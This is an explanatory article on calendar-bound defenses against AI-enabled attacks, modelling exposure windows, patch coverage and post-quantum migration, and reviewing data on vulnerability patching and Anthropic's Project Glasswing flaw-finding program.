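# Calendar-bound defenses against AI-enabled threats

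## What are calendar-bound defenses, and why does the date of a threat matter to them?

A calendar-bound defense is a protection against attack that takes a roughly fixed number of months or years to put in place, however fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves. It depends on steps such as passing a law, replacing a machine or signing up millions of users. These defenses have become a concern in AI policy because AI models make some attacks cheaper and easier, and the models may improve faster than defenders can complete these steps.

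Software repair shows the difference in speed. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser. Anthropic reported that after twenty minutes the model found a memory error of a kind that can let an attacker overwrite data. Three researchers at the company checked the error before it was reported to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and in that time the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla pulled in several engineering teams and shipped the fixes on February 24, a few weeks after the first report. Few organizations could do it faster, since Mozilla has more staff than most open-source projects and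 can update hundreds of millions of users at once.

A flaw in a hospital's infusion pump takes longer to fix. The manufacturer has to write a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) and test it. The hospital then has to check that the patch disturbs nothing else on its network, and find a time when staff can do without the pump. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, the page of a hospital-security program at a US government health research agency, says that active vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, while health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. The sign-off that a security patch waits for usually comes from the manufacturer or the hospital, although people often blame the regulator for the delay. The FDA, the US agency that oversees medical devices, typically does not need to review a change that only strengthens security. It holds the manufacturer responsible for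 validating every software change, and guidance from Indiana University adds that a patch may still need internal validation and approvals.

### The terms

Hardening means changing systems, rules or procedures so that a given attack fails or does less damage. Examples include patching a pump and requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers. The arrival date of a threat is when attackers, and not only the leading AI companies, can first use an offensive capability. The exposure window runs from the arrival date until the defense is in place. Coverage is the share of systems, suppliers or users that the defense protects at a given moment.

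Suppose that attackers get a tool that finds flaws in infusion pumps on January 1, and that hospitals finish patching the pumps one year later. The exposure window is twelve months. If hospitals have patched half of the pumps by July, coverage is 50 percent and the rest of the year is less dangerous than the beginning. The danger may not have fallen by half, though, because an attacker may need only one unpatched pump to get into a hospital's network.

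Defenses are calendar-bound to different degrees. Part of the hospital delay comes from a shortage of staff and testing equipment, and ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes up to $43 million for teams building automated tools to secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months". If they succeed, much of that year will turn out to have been work that machines can speed up, though the hospital would still have to take the pump out of use.

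### Delays that AI progress does not directly shorten

Legislation is the clearest example. A model can draft a bill in a minute, but a parliament still has to take it through every stage. The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers, on November 12, 2025, according to DSIT's memorandum to Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven months later, on October 19, 2026, ministers tabled a further amendment on AI-related incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Passing the bill will change little by itself. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, from the industry association ADS, explains that the law will come into force in phases and that many measures need secondary legislation,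 the detailed rules that ministers make under an act. The compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki, which is not a strong authority, expects the law to have substantive effect around 2028. If that is right, most of the bill's protection will arrive more than two years after its introduction.

Procurement adds another delay. A city water utility that wants new controllers has to get the money into a yearly budget, invite bids and sign a contract before anyone can install them. Certification, in the broad sense of producing evidence that a product is safe to use, also takes time. The maker of the infusion pump has to show that the patched version still delivers the right dose.

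Replacing physical equipment can take the longest. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article on access to AI for cyber defense, cites Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. Hardware with such flaws can stay in service for decades, so defenders depend on workarounds.

Some defenses are slow to put in place because they depend on people outside the organization that wants them. A bank that stops verifying customers by voice has to get each of them to register a phone or a security key, including those who ignore its letters. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA achieves little if a customer it turns away can buy from a competitor that does not screen, so the defense depends on agreement among many suppliers in many countries. These delays also tend to follow one another. For example, a utility cannot budget for equipment that meets a new rule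 until it knows what the rule will require.

Skilled staff are harder to classify. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that even if hospitals and utilities raise their pay, training security specialists could take years. AI may do part of the specialists' work, but someone in a regulated hospital still has to supervise the tool and integrate it without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that this ability takes time to develop.

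### Why a dangerous capability does not stay rare

Slow defenses are a bigger problem because a few careful companies are unlikely to remain the only ones able to run the most dangerous models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy can target the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, or a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training a frontier model costs more every year, while reaching a level that somebody has already reached costs less. Misuse is a problem of fixed levels because a model good enough to help with an attack on the grid remains good enough after better models have overtaken it.

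The cost of developing a model with a given capability falls partly because chips improve and partly because developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year and that better methods add a gain of about 3 times a year. At the second rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. More recent estimates are higher and vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy because it rests on few models and debatable statistics, but several methods of estimation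 show the requirement falling severalfold each year. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Once a strong model exists, distillation makes the next one at its level cheaper to produce.

Prices for running models follow the same two paths. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running benchmark tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the newest, best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

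How much this changes an arrival date depends heavily on the rate. If a capability initially costs $100 million to reach and a group of attackers has $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The attackers would wait a little over four years at a factor of 3, two years at 10, and less than fourteen months at 60. This calculation is artificial because few attackers would train their own model. They can download an open-weight model instead, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that these lag the frontier by about eight months. Still, the calculation shows why nobody can determine an arrival date far in advance.

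### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders have a fair idea of what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner's examples of preparation, many of which don't require AI, include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building frontier models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

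Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by controlling chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and building in safeguards. Toner does not object to using such measures to gain time. To work permanently, though, they would have to cover smaller and smaller users with increasingly ordinary computers. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

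Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Even so, Toner concedes that progress may be so fast, or adaptation so hard, that severe attacks come before defenses are ready. There would be hardly any buffer if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in wide use much better at hacking, which is one of the failures Toner lists.

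Better AI can help with the analysis and paperwork for a calendar-bound defense, but the defense must still wait for a planned outage, a budget or a vote. This limits the common argument that defenders will always have better AI than attackers and can use each new model to guard against the previous one. Toner grants that this approach may work to some extent in some cases. It works best where the defense consists of tasks a model can do, such as finding and fixing flaws in source code.

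### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) stated the idea earlier and in more general terms. It describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Safeguards on models and limits on their release act on the first two steps. Adaptation covers everything society can do about the other three.

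Bernardi and colleagues' running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to one recipient. A company can make the crime harder to attempt by keeping staff names and contact details out of reach, which they call avoidance. Defense makes an attempt fail, and here the company can train employees to recognize the messages and restrict who may open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, remedy limits the damage, for example through misleading documents planted among the real ones. The same three categories apply to an attack on a power grid, where remedy would include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the network.

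They acknowledge that societies adapt slowly. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People have to share an understanding of the problem, institutions need the money and skill to respond, and some responses require countries to coordinate. Road safety is a more encouraging example, though progress there was slow too. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the framework, reports that deaths rose with the number of cars for much of the twentieth century and began to fall only around 1970. It attributes the decline to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving.

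Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread. This is a sensible way to compare defenses, but it leaves aside what happens when capabilities spread sooner.

### Why ask about an earlier threat?

People who do AI research or release models can affect when a threat arrives. A company may publish the weights of a strong model, or an academic may post a method that makes existing models better at writing attack code. Either may give attackers a capability weeks or months earlier than they would otherwise have had it, and that interval is called the advance. The advance is hard to undo, because Barnett classes both continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse.

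When a threat arrives early, the added harm depends partly on which defenses stay on their original schedule. Suppose a tool for finding software flaws reaches attackers in March instead of September. A browser maker that starts work when the tool appears, and needs three weeks to finish, is exposed for three weeks either way. A hospital that will replace its old scanners in 2029, because the money won't be available until then, is exposed for six more months. That difference would shrink if the early arrival frightened the hospital's board into finding the money sooner.

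Many papers may bring a threat forward only slightly. Someone else might have published the same method a month later, and progress also depends on investment, chip supply and product development, which one paper does not speed up much. Holding work back also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon write that restricted release delays useful products, makes it hard for outsiders to check what developers say about their models, and creates a divide between those who have access and those who do not. A researcher weighing publication against delay needs some idea of how much more harm a threat could do if it arrived a few months earlier.

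A few months is a large part of the time available. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to match the new American models with strong hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Patching health care technology at scale can take longer than that.

Three defenses serve as test cases. Repairing software and aging infrastructure depends on maintenance windows, budgets and equipment that owners expect to keep for decades. Screening synthetic DNA orders, a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, works only as well as the least careful supplier allows. Replacing logins and identity checks that deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's voice or face) can fool requires millions of people to change a habit.

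## How does an earlier threat change the exposure window?

Two dates are enough for a first answer. Let T_o be the arrival date of an offensive capability and T_d the date on which the defense is complete. The length of the exposure window is then

W = max(0, T_d − T_o)

The maximum keeps the window from becoming negative. If the defense is complete before the threat arrives, W is zero because attackers have nothing to exploit.

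If a threat arrives δ months earlier and the defenders keep to their schedule, a window that would have existed anyway grows by δ months. If the defenders would have finished before the threat arrived, a window opens only when δ is larger than their lead, and its length is the difference. For example, if hospitals are due to finish patching their infusion pumps four months before an attack tool appears, they will still finish in time if the tool appears three months early, but they will be exposed for two months if it appears six months early.

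*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) applies the same formula to a single software flaw, starting the clock when somebody discovers it. The window is the time defenders need to repair the flaw minus the time attackers need to write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). AI divides the exploit-writing time by some factor. If the repair takes 60 days and the exploit takes 30, the window lasts 30 days. AI that writes exploits three times as fast lengthens it to 50 days. Even an instant exploit would lengthen it only to 60, so after a certain point attackers gain little from more speed, and nearly all of the window is repair time.

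Nobody knows when the threat or the defense will arrive. If every possible arrival date for the threat moves earlier by the same small amount, the expected exposure window grows by that amount multiplied by the probability that the threat comes before the defense. If that probability is 40 percent, moving the threat one month earlier adds about twelve days on average.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the dates as random to ask when a private head start for defenders is worthwhile. It helps only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute for the withheld model and before the developer releases it to everyone. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average. If defenders need a year on average, a six-month head start succeeds about 32 percent of the time. That figure is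 too high for calendar-bound defenses because it assumes a distribution in which many defenders finish very quickly, whereas a defense that always takes twelve months cannot be ready in six.

### The response share

An early threat may also make defenders finish early. The response share, ρ, is the fraction of the advance that they recover by doing so. They finish ρδ months sooner, and the window grows by (1 − ρ)δ months. If the threat comes six months early and the hospitals respond by finishing two months early, ρ is one third and the window grows by four months. ρ is 0 for the hospital that cannot replace its scanners before 2029, and 1 for the browser maker whose three weeks of work begin when the threat appears.

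Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers the same problem on a much larger scale, asking what would happen if all progress came a year early. The value of the advance depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year early. If the end date is fixed, for example by the sun burning out, people trade a year at today's quality of life for a year at a later, better one. If progress itself brings the end, through some final weapon, the end comes a year early too and people lose a year.

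Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how faster technological progress affects the risk of human extinction. In their basic model, the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, so faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level, and total risk falls or stays the same. They also give a case in which this result fails. Danger grows with technology as (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster progress, while safety measures improve on a fixed calendar and multiply the danger by (1 + t)^−2. Total risk, the area under the resulting danger curve, is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. It is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and infinite when k reaches 1. Calendar-bound defenses fit this second case to the extent that their schedules are fixed.

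The response share also depends on what kind of work brings the threat forward. Suppose hospitals start preparing when a capability appears in a frontier model and need twelve months to finish, while attackers get the capability eight months after it appears. The exposure window is four months. If a research discovery brings both the frontier model and its later imitations forward by three months, the window stays at four months because the hospitals also start three months sooner. If a company instead releases the weights of an existing model three months early, what Toner calls the adaptation buffer shrinks from eight months to five, and the window grows to seven.

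Pressure can raise the response share. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) draws on an older model by Arora and colleagues, in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a software flaw secret and the vendor decides when to patch it. A deadline makes the vendor patch sooner, and the best deadline gives the vendor some time, but not an unlimited amount. This works when the vendor could have patched sooner anyway, but it is less clear what a deadline does for a utility that is waiting for next year's budget.

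The response share, ρ, can be negative. In Faghani's model, AI tools can report flaws faster than an organization's staff can repair them. The backlog then grows, staff get worse at sorting it, and dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. If a threat arrives six months early and this delays repairs by three months, ρ is −0.5 and the window grows by nine months. Which values are realistic can be judged only from the record of how defenders have reacted to past warnings.

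### From the length of the window to the harm

The formula for W treats a defense as absent until the day it is complete, although most defenses protect some targets long before others. An early account by the security writer Bruce Schneier, *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure* (2000), allowed for this by defining the window's size as the area under a curve of risk over time. The curve rises as news of a flaw spreads and falls as people install the patch. A year later, Schneier added that the risk never returns to zero because many computers lack the latest patches.

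Computing such an area takes two ingredients. One is coverage, written C(t) because it changes over time. The other is the harm rate, h, which is the harm that attackers would do per year if no target had any protection. It may change with the time since the threat arrived. Expected harm is

H = ∫ h(t − T_o)(1 − C(t)) dt

where the integral starts at T_o. At each moment, the harm rate is multiplied by the share of targets still unprotected, and H adds up the results.

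If the harm rate jumps to a constant h0 on the arrival date, an earlier arrival does not change the harm after the old arrival date, because the defenders' schedule stays the same. It only adds harm before that date, when coverage is at its lowest. Each extra month therefore adds h0(1 − C(T_o)) of harm, with h0 expressed per month.

For example, suppose coverage rises evenly from 0 to 1 over four years and h0 is 1 per year, so a year without any protection results in one unit of harm. The area under the curve is a triangle with base 4 − T_o and height (4 − T_o)/4, so H = (4 − T_o)²/8.

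| Arrival date | Targets unprotected on arrival | Exposure window | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 25% | 12 months | 0.125 |
| Year 2.5 | 37.5% | 18 months | 0.281 |
| Year 1 | 75% | 36 months | 1.125 |
| Year 0.5 | 87.5% | 42 months | 1.531 |

Moving the arrival date from year 3 to year 2.5 lengthens the window by half but more than doubles the harm, because more targets are open to attack during the added months than at any later date. Moving it from year 1 to year 0.5 raises the harm by only 36 percent, but this adds 0.406 units of harm, compared with 0.156 for the move from year 3. Comparing only the percentages would therefore give the wrong answer about which change is worse.

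The percentages also depend on the assumption that coverage rises in a straight line. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, with half of the machines patched after about 100 days. On that curve, if the harm rate is constant, moving the threat thirty days earlier raises expected harm by about 23 percent, whether the threat arrives early or late in the rollout. The absolute increase is still larger early in the rollout, because coverage is lower then.

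The benefit of a faster response also depends on how many targets are already protected when the threat arrives. Suppose again that the threat arrives at year 2.5 instead of year 3, and that the defenders recover all six months by finishing at year 3.5. The window still lasts twelve months, but the harm depends on when they sped up. If they had notice from the beginning and ran the whole rollout six months ahead of schedule, the harm stays at 0.125. If they sped up only when the threat appeared, 37.5 percent of the targets were still unprotected then, and the harm is 0.188.

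Landolt and colleagues combine the same elements in a game between an attacker and a defender. AI helps both sides with technical work, but a patch takes nine weeks after release to reach full coverage, however good the AI is. They compared five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, giving both sides the same model each time. From the weakest model to the strongest, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per weekly round. The defender's total losses hardly changed, going from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. Faster patch writing roughly made up for the earlier attacks, despite the fixed rollout. When only the defender had the newest model, losses fell to 9.47. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the figures, because five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated how much each model helps.

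### Attackers who spread gradually

A capability seldom reaches every attacker on the same day. Schneier writes that only a few people know about a flaw at first, and their number grows exponentially once somebody publishes an automatic attack tool. Lohn and Jackson estimate the exploitable share of systems by multiplying the share of flaws that have an exploit by the share of systems without the patch. For a flaw that became public before its patch existed, their estimate peaks at 41 percent after 55 days and is still 8.5 percent after a year.

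An earlier arrival adds less harm when the threat spreads gradually. In the worked example, if the harm rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1 during the first year after arrival, a threat that arrives at year 3 does 0.042 units of harm, and one that arrives at year 2.5 does 0.135. Arriving half a year earlier adds 0.094 units, compared with 0.156 when all attackers start at once. Each month of earlier arrival adds h0 times the average unprotected share during the year of spreading, which is lower than the unprotected share on the arrival date because more targets gain protection during that year.

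This calculation assumes that the threat arrives earlier by the same amount for all attackers, which is often unrealistic. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, so an early public release brings its attacks forward very little. The same release may bring an unskilled criminal's attacks forward by years. A careful estimate would use a separate arrival date, advance and harm rate for each group of attackers, and add the results.

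Fast growth can outweigh the benefit of a slow start. If the number of attackers doubles every three months, a threat that arrives three months earlier means twice as many attackers on every later date, until no recruits are left. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) study a case in which attackers multiply around each vulnerability. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders both discover and patch vulnerabilities. Real networks have a limited number of machines, so exploits can't become infinite in practice, but the condition is still useful. AI that speeds up both sides by the same proportion can break it, because a different step of the defense may become the bottleneck and attackers then outgrow it.

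### Coverage that protects little until it passes a threshold

The factor 1 − C(t) means that protecting half of the targets prevents half of the harm. This is reasonable if attackers strike at random and the targets are independent, but not if attackers can look for the weakest target, as a buyer of dangerous DNA can.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from an American think tank, describes a model of such a buyer. The buyer may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent made almost no difference, but protection rose rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. IFP sets a target of 80 percent but warns that this is not a sharp threshold.

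In a stylized version of the four-year rollout, coverage gives no protection until it reaches 50 percent at year 2. Protection then rises evenly and becomes complete at year 4. A threat that arrives at year 1 now does 2 units of harm instead of 1.125. Moving its arrival to year 0.5 adds another 0.5 units, as much as if the rollout had not begun, because coverage gives no protection during the first two years. Moving the arrival from year 3 to year 2.5 adds 0.313 units, twice as much as without the threshold.

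A network of computers can also have a threshold, for a different reason. In Faghani's model, a compromised machine endangers the machines that trust it, and a break-in spreads by itself once it moves between machines faster than defenders can contain it. Each unrepaired flaw makes that threshold easier to reach.

Partial coverage can also protect targets that are not covered. IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that police used to trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did. How much partial coverage protects therefore depends on whether attackers can tell which targets are uncovered.

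### A defense that has stalled

Some defenses make no progress for years, for example because a bill dies in committee or no agency has the money to enforce it. T_d is then infinite, and the window has no end whether or not the threat comes early. An earlier threat still adds exposure at the start of the window, but it does not delay the defense.

Suppose coverage has stalled at 40 percent and h0 is 1 per year. A six-month advance adds 0.3 units of harm. Each later year adds 0.6 units, with or without the advance. After five years the total is 3.3 units instead of 3.0. The early release accounts for 0.3 of those units and the stall for the other 3.0, so blaming the company that released the capability early for the whole total would overstate its part elevenfold.

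The effect of an earlier threat depends on what triggers the defense. If a legislature will act only after a serious attack, and then needs two years, an earlier attack brings an earlier law. The window stays at two years, and the response share is 1. An early attack could also shorten the window. If it comes six months sooner and alarms the legislature enough that the law is finished a year sooner, the response share is 2 and the window shrinks by six months. This is a weak argument for speeding up a threat, because the attack would have to be alarming enough to move a legislature but small enough to be worth suffering.

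### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have long used a relative of this model to plan for quantum computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption now in use, and the replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, take years to install. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations need to migrate before such a machine exists, and even sooner if their systems must keep secrets for a long time. Mosca's inequality turns this into a test. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years that migration takes, and Z the years until the machine arrives. An organization has to act if

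X + Y > Z

Without X, the inequality X + Y > Z is the condition for an open exposure window, with Y in place of T_d and Z in place of T_o, both counted from today. X is included because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it when the machine arrives. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years (X), migration takes five (Y), and the machine is twelve years away (Z). The ministry will finish migrating seven years before the machine arrives, so W is zero, but messages it sends between year 2 and year 5 will become readable while they still need to be secret. That three-year span equals X + Y − Z. If the machine arrives a year sooner, the span will be four years.

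The inequality gives only a yes or no answer, and a planner usually also wants to know how much waiting costs. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) uses Mosca's test as a feasibility check, then expresses the risk to each system as money lost per unit of time. This is close to the monthly loss h0(1 − C(T_o)), but for a delay by the defender instead of an earlier threat. Starting the whole rollout a month later does the same damage as a threat that comes a month earlier, because only the gap between the two schedules matters.

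*GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, shows that when the machine's arrival date is uncertain, the best policy is to migrate once the probability of its arrival passes a threshold, and that Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the date is known. It applies this analysis to the 2035 limit on vulnerable encryption in a plan by NIST, the US standards agency. If migration takes three years, data that must stay secret for five years has about an 18 percent chance of exposure. The chance rises to about 83 percent for data that must stay secret for thirty years, so one deadline for everybody is far too late for the longest-lived secrets.

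A late start can matter more than a long migration. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies Mosca's rule to Bitcoin and Ethereum, whose users would have to agree on new digital signatures. If the two networks start in 2026, they finish between about 2029 and 2031, at least four years before a quantum computer that arrives as early as 2035. They could therefore still finish in time if the machine arrived years sooner. In the scenarios tested, the networks were at risk only if governance disputes delayed the start until about 2033 and the machine came early.

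## Why does it take so long to fix known software flaws?

Fixing a flaw takes work from several groups that don't answer to one another, and much of the delay comes from one group waiting for the next. A flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library that runs on billions of devices, is one example. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found that an attacker could forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, making a fake bank site look genuine. The library's developers have released a patch. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the flaw and the process that such findings go through.

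### From discovery to installation

The model produces only a candidate, which may be a crash or a guess about a weakness. A person then has to reproduce the problem, judge how severe it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, who look after the project's code. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms for most of this work, and they can't keep up with the model. The company counted more than 29,000 candidates in October, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

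The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and sets a date for making it public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. By convention, maintainers get 90 days. If they release a patch sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing, so that users have time to install it.

Maintainers have to repeat part of the checking. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that they need to know whether the bug is a security problem, whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether somebody else has already reported it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That figure dates from May, so it can include only the bugs that maintainers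 had fixed by then, which were probably the easier ones.

The wolfSSL patch protects a device only once it is installed there. A router maker, for example, has to build the new version into its own software, test it and send it out, and some older routers will never get it. When an update arrives, a business typically tries it on a few machines, gets approval and waits for a change window, a period in which staff may interrupt the service. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the patched code with the old code to work out what the flaw was.

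### How fast organizations install patches

The best records are of flaws that attackers are already using. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of these known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which had more than 1,500 entries in February 2026. Verizon's annual breach study looked at how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with these flaws. In 2025 they fully fixed 26 percent, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, since they left most unfinished.

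One reason is that the median organization had more to fix, with 16 known exploited vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 the year before. Attackers also relied more on such flaws, which were the way in for 31 percent of breaches with a known entry point, up from 20 percent. Exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the incidents to between November 2024 and October 2025, so the decline began before Mythos Preview was finding flaws.

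Qualys, which sells vulnerability management, supplied part of Verizon's evidence. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* uses more than a billion Qualys records to track the share of instances (one flaw on one system) still open each week after CISA lists a flaw. In 2025, 35 percent of instances were still open after 28 days, up from 27 percent in 2024. The share then fell more slowly, leaving 9 percent, or about 47 million instances, with no prospect of a fix soon.

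Qualys also gives a median of 9 days from detecting an instance of a flaw to closing it. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because the two figures measure different things. A company with a thousand affected laptops may patch half of them in nine days and still need weeks to reach the last one. In the exposure model, coverage rises quickly at first and then nearly stops, and the slow part helps an attacker who needs only one unpatched machine.

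The number of instances grew 7.7-fold in four years, from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Verizon suggested that the curve might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that depends on human triage, change windows and approvals. Qualys accepts this interpretation and concludes that more staff and better tools of the existing kind won't close the gap. It recommends automated repair, which it promotes under its own brand, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

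Qualys's totals only partly support the idea that patching is near a fixed limit. The number of instances still open after 28 days grew from 31 million in 2021 to 184 million in 2025. The share still open fell from an implied 45 percent in 2021 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 35 percent in 2025, which is more variation than a fixed limit would suggest. Organizations also closed about nine times as many instances within 28 days in 2025 as in 2021, but this doesn't mean they did nine times the work, because one automatic update can close thousands of instances. Patching did slow down when the load jumped by 78 percent in a single year, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity.

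Policy also accounts for some of the delay. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and lets less dangerous ones wait. The shortest deadline, three days, applies to a flaw that is in the KEV catalog, affects a publicly exposed system, can be attacked automatically and gives the attacker total control. The agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt these timelines, and FedRAMP (2026), the program that authorizes cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules.

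The three-day limit is a third of Qualys's median. The law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. A 2021 directive also set deadlines but did not penalize agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. If agencies meet the three-day limit, that will suggest much of the usual wait for approval was avoidable.

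### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project gave about 50 partner organizations access to Mythos Preview, an AI model Anthropic had not released to the public, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It is a rough test of what happens when AI greatly speeds up the discovery of flaws while most of the later steps still depend on people.

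Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Partners with their own engineers could act on the results quickly. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. By May 22 the model had found 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

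Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. Some had probably fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic may have missed the patches. It also conceded that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, the totals had risen to 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Although maintainers had fixed more vulnerabilities, the number of reports without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

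The 90-day period no longer explains much of the delay. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those early reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Some never needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports unchecked at the maintainers' request, and some of those must have been false alarms.

### Two counts of the fixes

Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in November, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The figure of 629 was still in the news at the end of the month, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but it matches the dashboard of November 2, so maintainers did not make the other 412 fixes after Garrity's count. (The 18,000 issues in the headline were in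 Anthropic's own systems and have nothing to do with either number.)

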